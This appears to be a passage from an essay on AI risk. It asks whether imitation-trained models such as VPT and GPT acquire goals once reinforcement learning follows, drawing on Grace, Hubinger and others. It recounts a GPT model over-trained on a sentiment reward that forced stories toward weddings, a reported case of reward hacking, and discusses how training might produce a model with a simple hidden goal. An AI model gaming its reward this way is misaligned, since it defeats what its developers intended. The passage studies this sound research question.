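Grace adds a similar caution to the guess about reflexes: "But present systems aren't the concern." The argument is about systems more capable than people, which might be different inside. But if the concern is never about present systems, no experiment on them can count against it. Advocates of the argument would need to say at what level of competence they expect lasting aims to appear, so that researchers could look for them there.

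Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that the objections disappear if the argument for AI risk changes slightly. Someone could similarly answer the argument from VPT by narrowing the claim that all training tends to produce goals to cover only training that rewards outcomes. The foundation model would then not be a counterexample.

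### When reward training follows

Developers usually train models further after imitation. Dharna and colleagues (August 2026) describe the standard recipe for foundation models as training on vast amounts of internet data, then using reinforcement learning to teach particular skills such as mathematics and coding. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues likewise trained Dreamer 4 by imitation first, then by reinforcement learning inside its world model, so the agent practiced only in predicted video, not in the game itself.

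VPT shows that imitation without any objective can supply the skills that make a later reward effective. When Baker and colleagues trained the early-game model with rewards, it learned to make diamond pickaxes. A network that started with random weights and got the same rewards never learned to collect logs reliably. Without a penalty for straying from its original behavior, even the early-game model stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, probably because it forgot skills before it had a chance to use them.

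It is less clear whether reward training turns a predictor into an agent. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain that the trained model is still a predictor, one that now predicts only the kind of person or text that earns high reward. In one alternative, training keeps the planning machinery that the model used to predict a helpful character and discards the rest of the character. In another, training produces a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward, because these take less space in the network than a full description of the desired behavior. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a penalty like the one OpenAI used for VPT could help keep the model a predictor.

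The reward-trained VPT could be predicting players who go straight for diamonds, or it could be trying to get diamonds itself. It got an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes and diamonds in almost 20 per cent, compared with 57 and 15 per cent for OpenAI's contractors with the same objective. But it made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 12 per cent for the contractors. The model can't simply be imitating a typical contractor, though it might be imitating the faster players in the online videos.

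*GROOT* (2023) reports that the reward-trained VPT lost the ability to do most tasks outside the path to diamonds. This would fit an agent that had discarded whatever didn't help it get diamonds. But the model takes no instructions, so a low score on a task such as hunting sheep might mean only that it no longer tends to hunt them.

Dharna and colleagues recount a clearer case of reward training narrowing a predictor's behavior. A team at OpenAI led by Paul Christiano accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and the model turned every story towards a wedding party. The plot usually led there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. We would expect a system with an objective to reach the same outcome in different ways like this. But the model may just have learned to give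 words about weddings a high probability everywhere, and the testers tried only prompts from fiction.

More recent work on language models also treats the model as a predictor that can play many characters, but gives later training a larger role. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on adapting a model's persona to its task, summarizes Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model. On this account, training on text lets a model simulate many personas, and later training and the context together shape which one it expresses. A model that shows no consistent aim after imitation training could therefore acquire one if later training repeatedly selected a persona with that aim.
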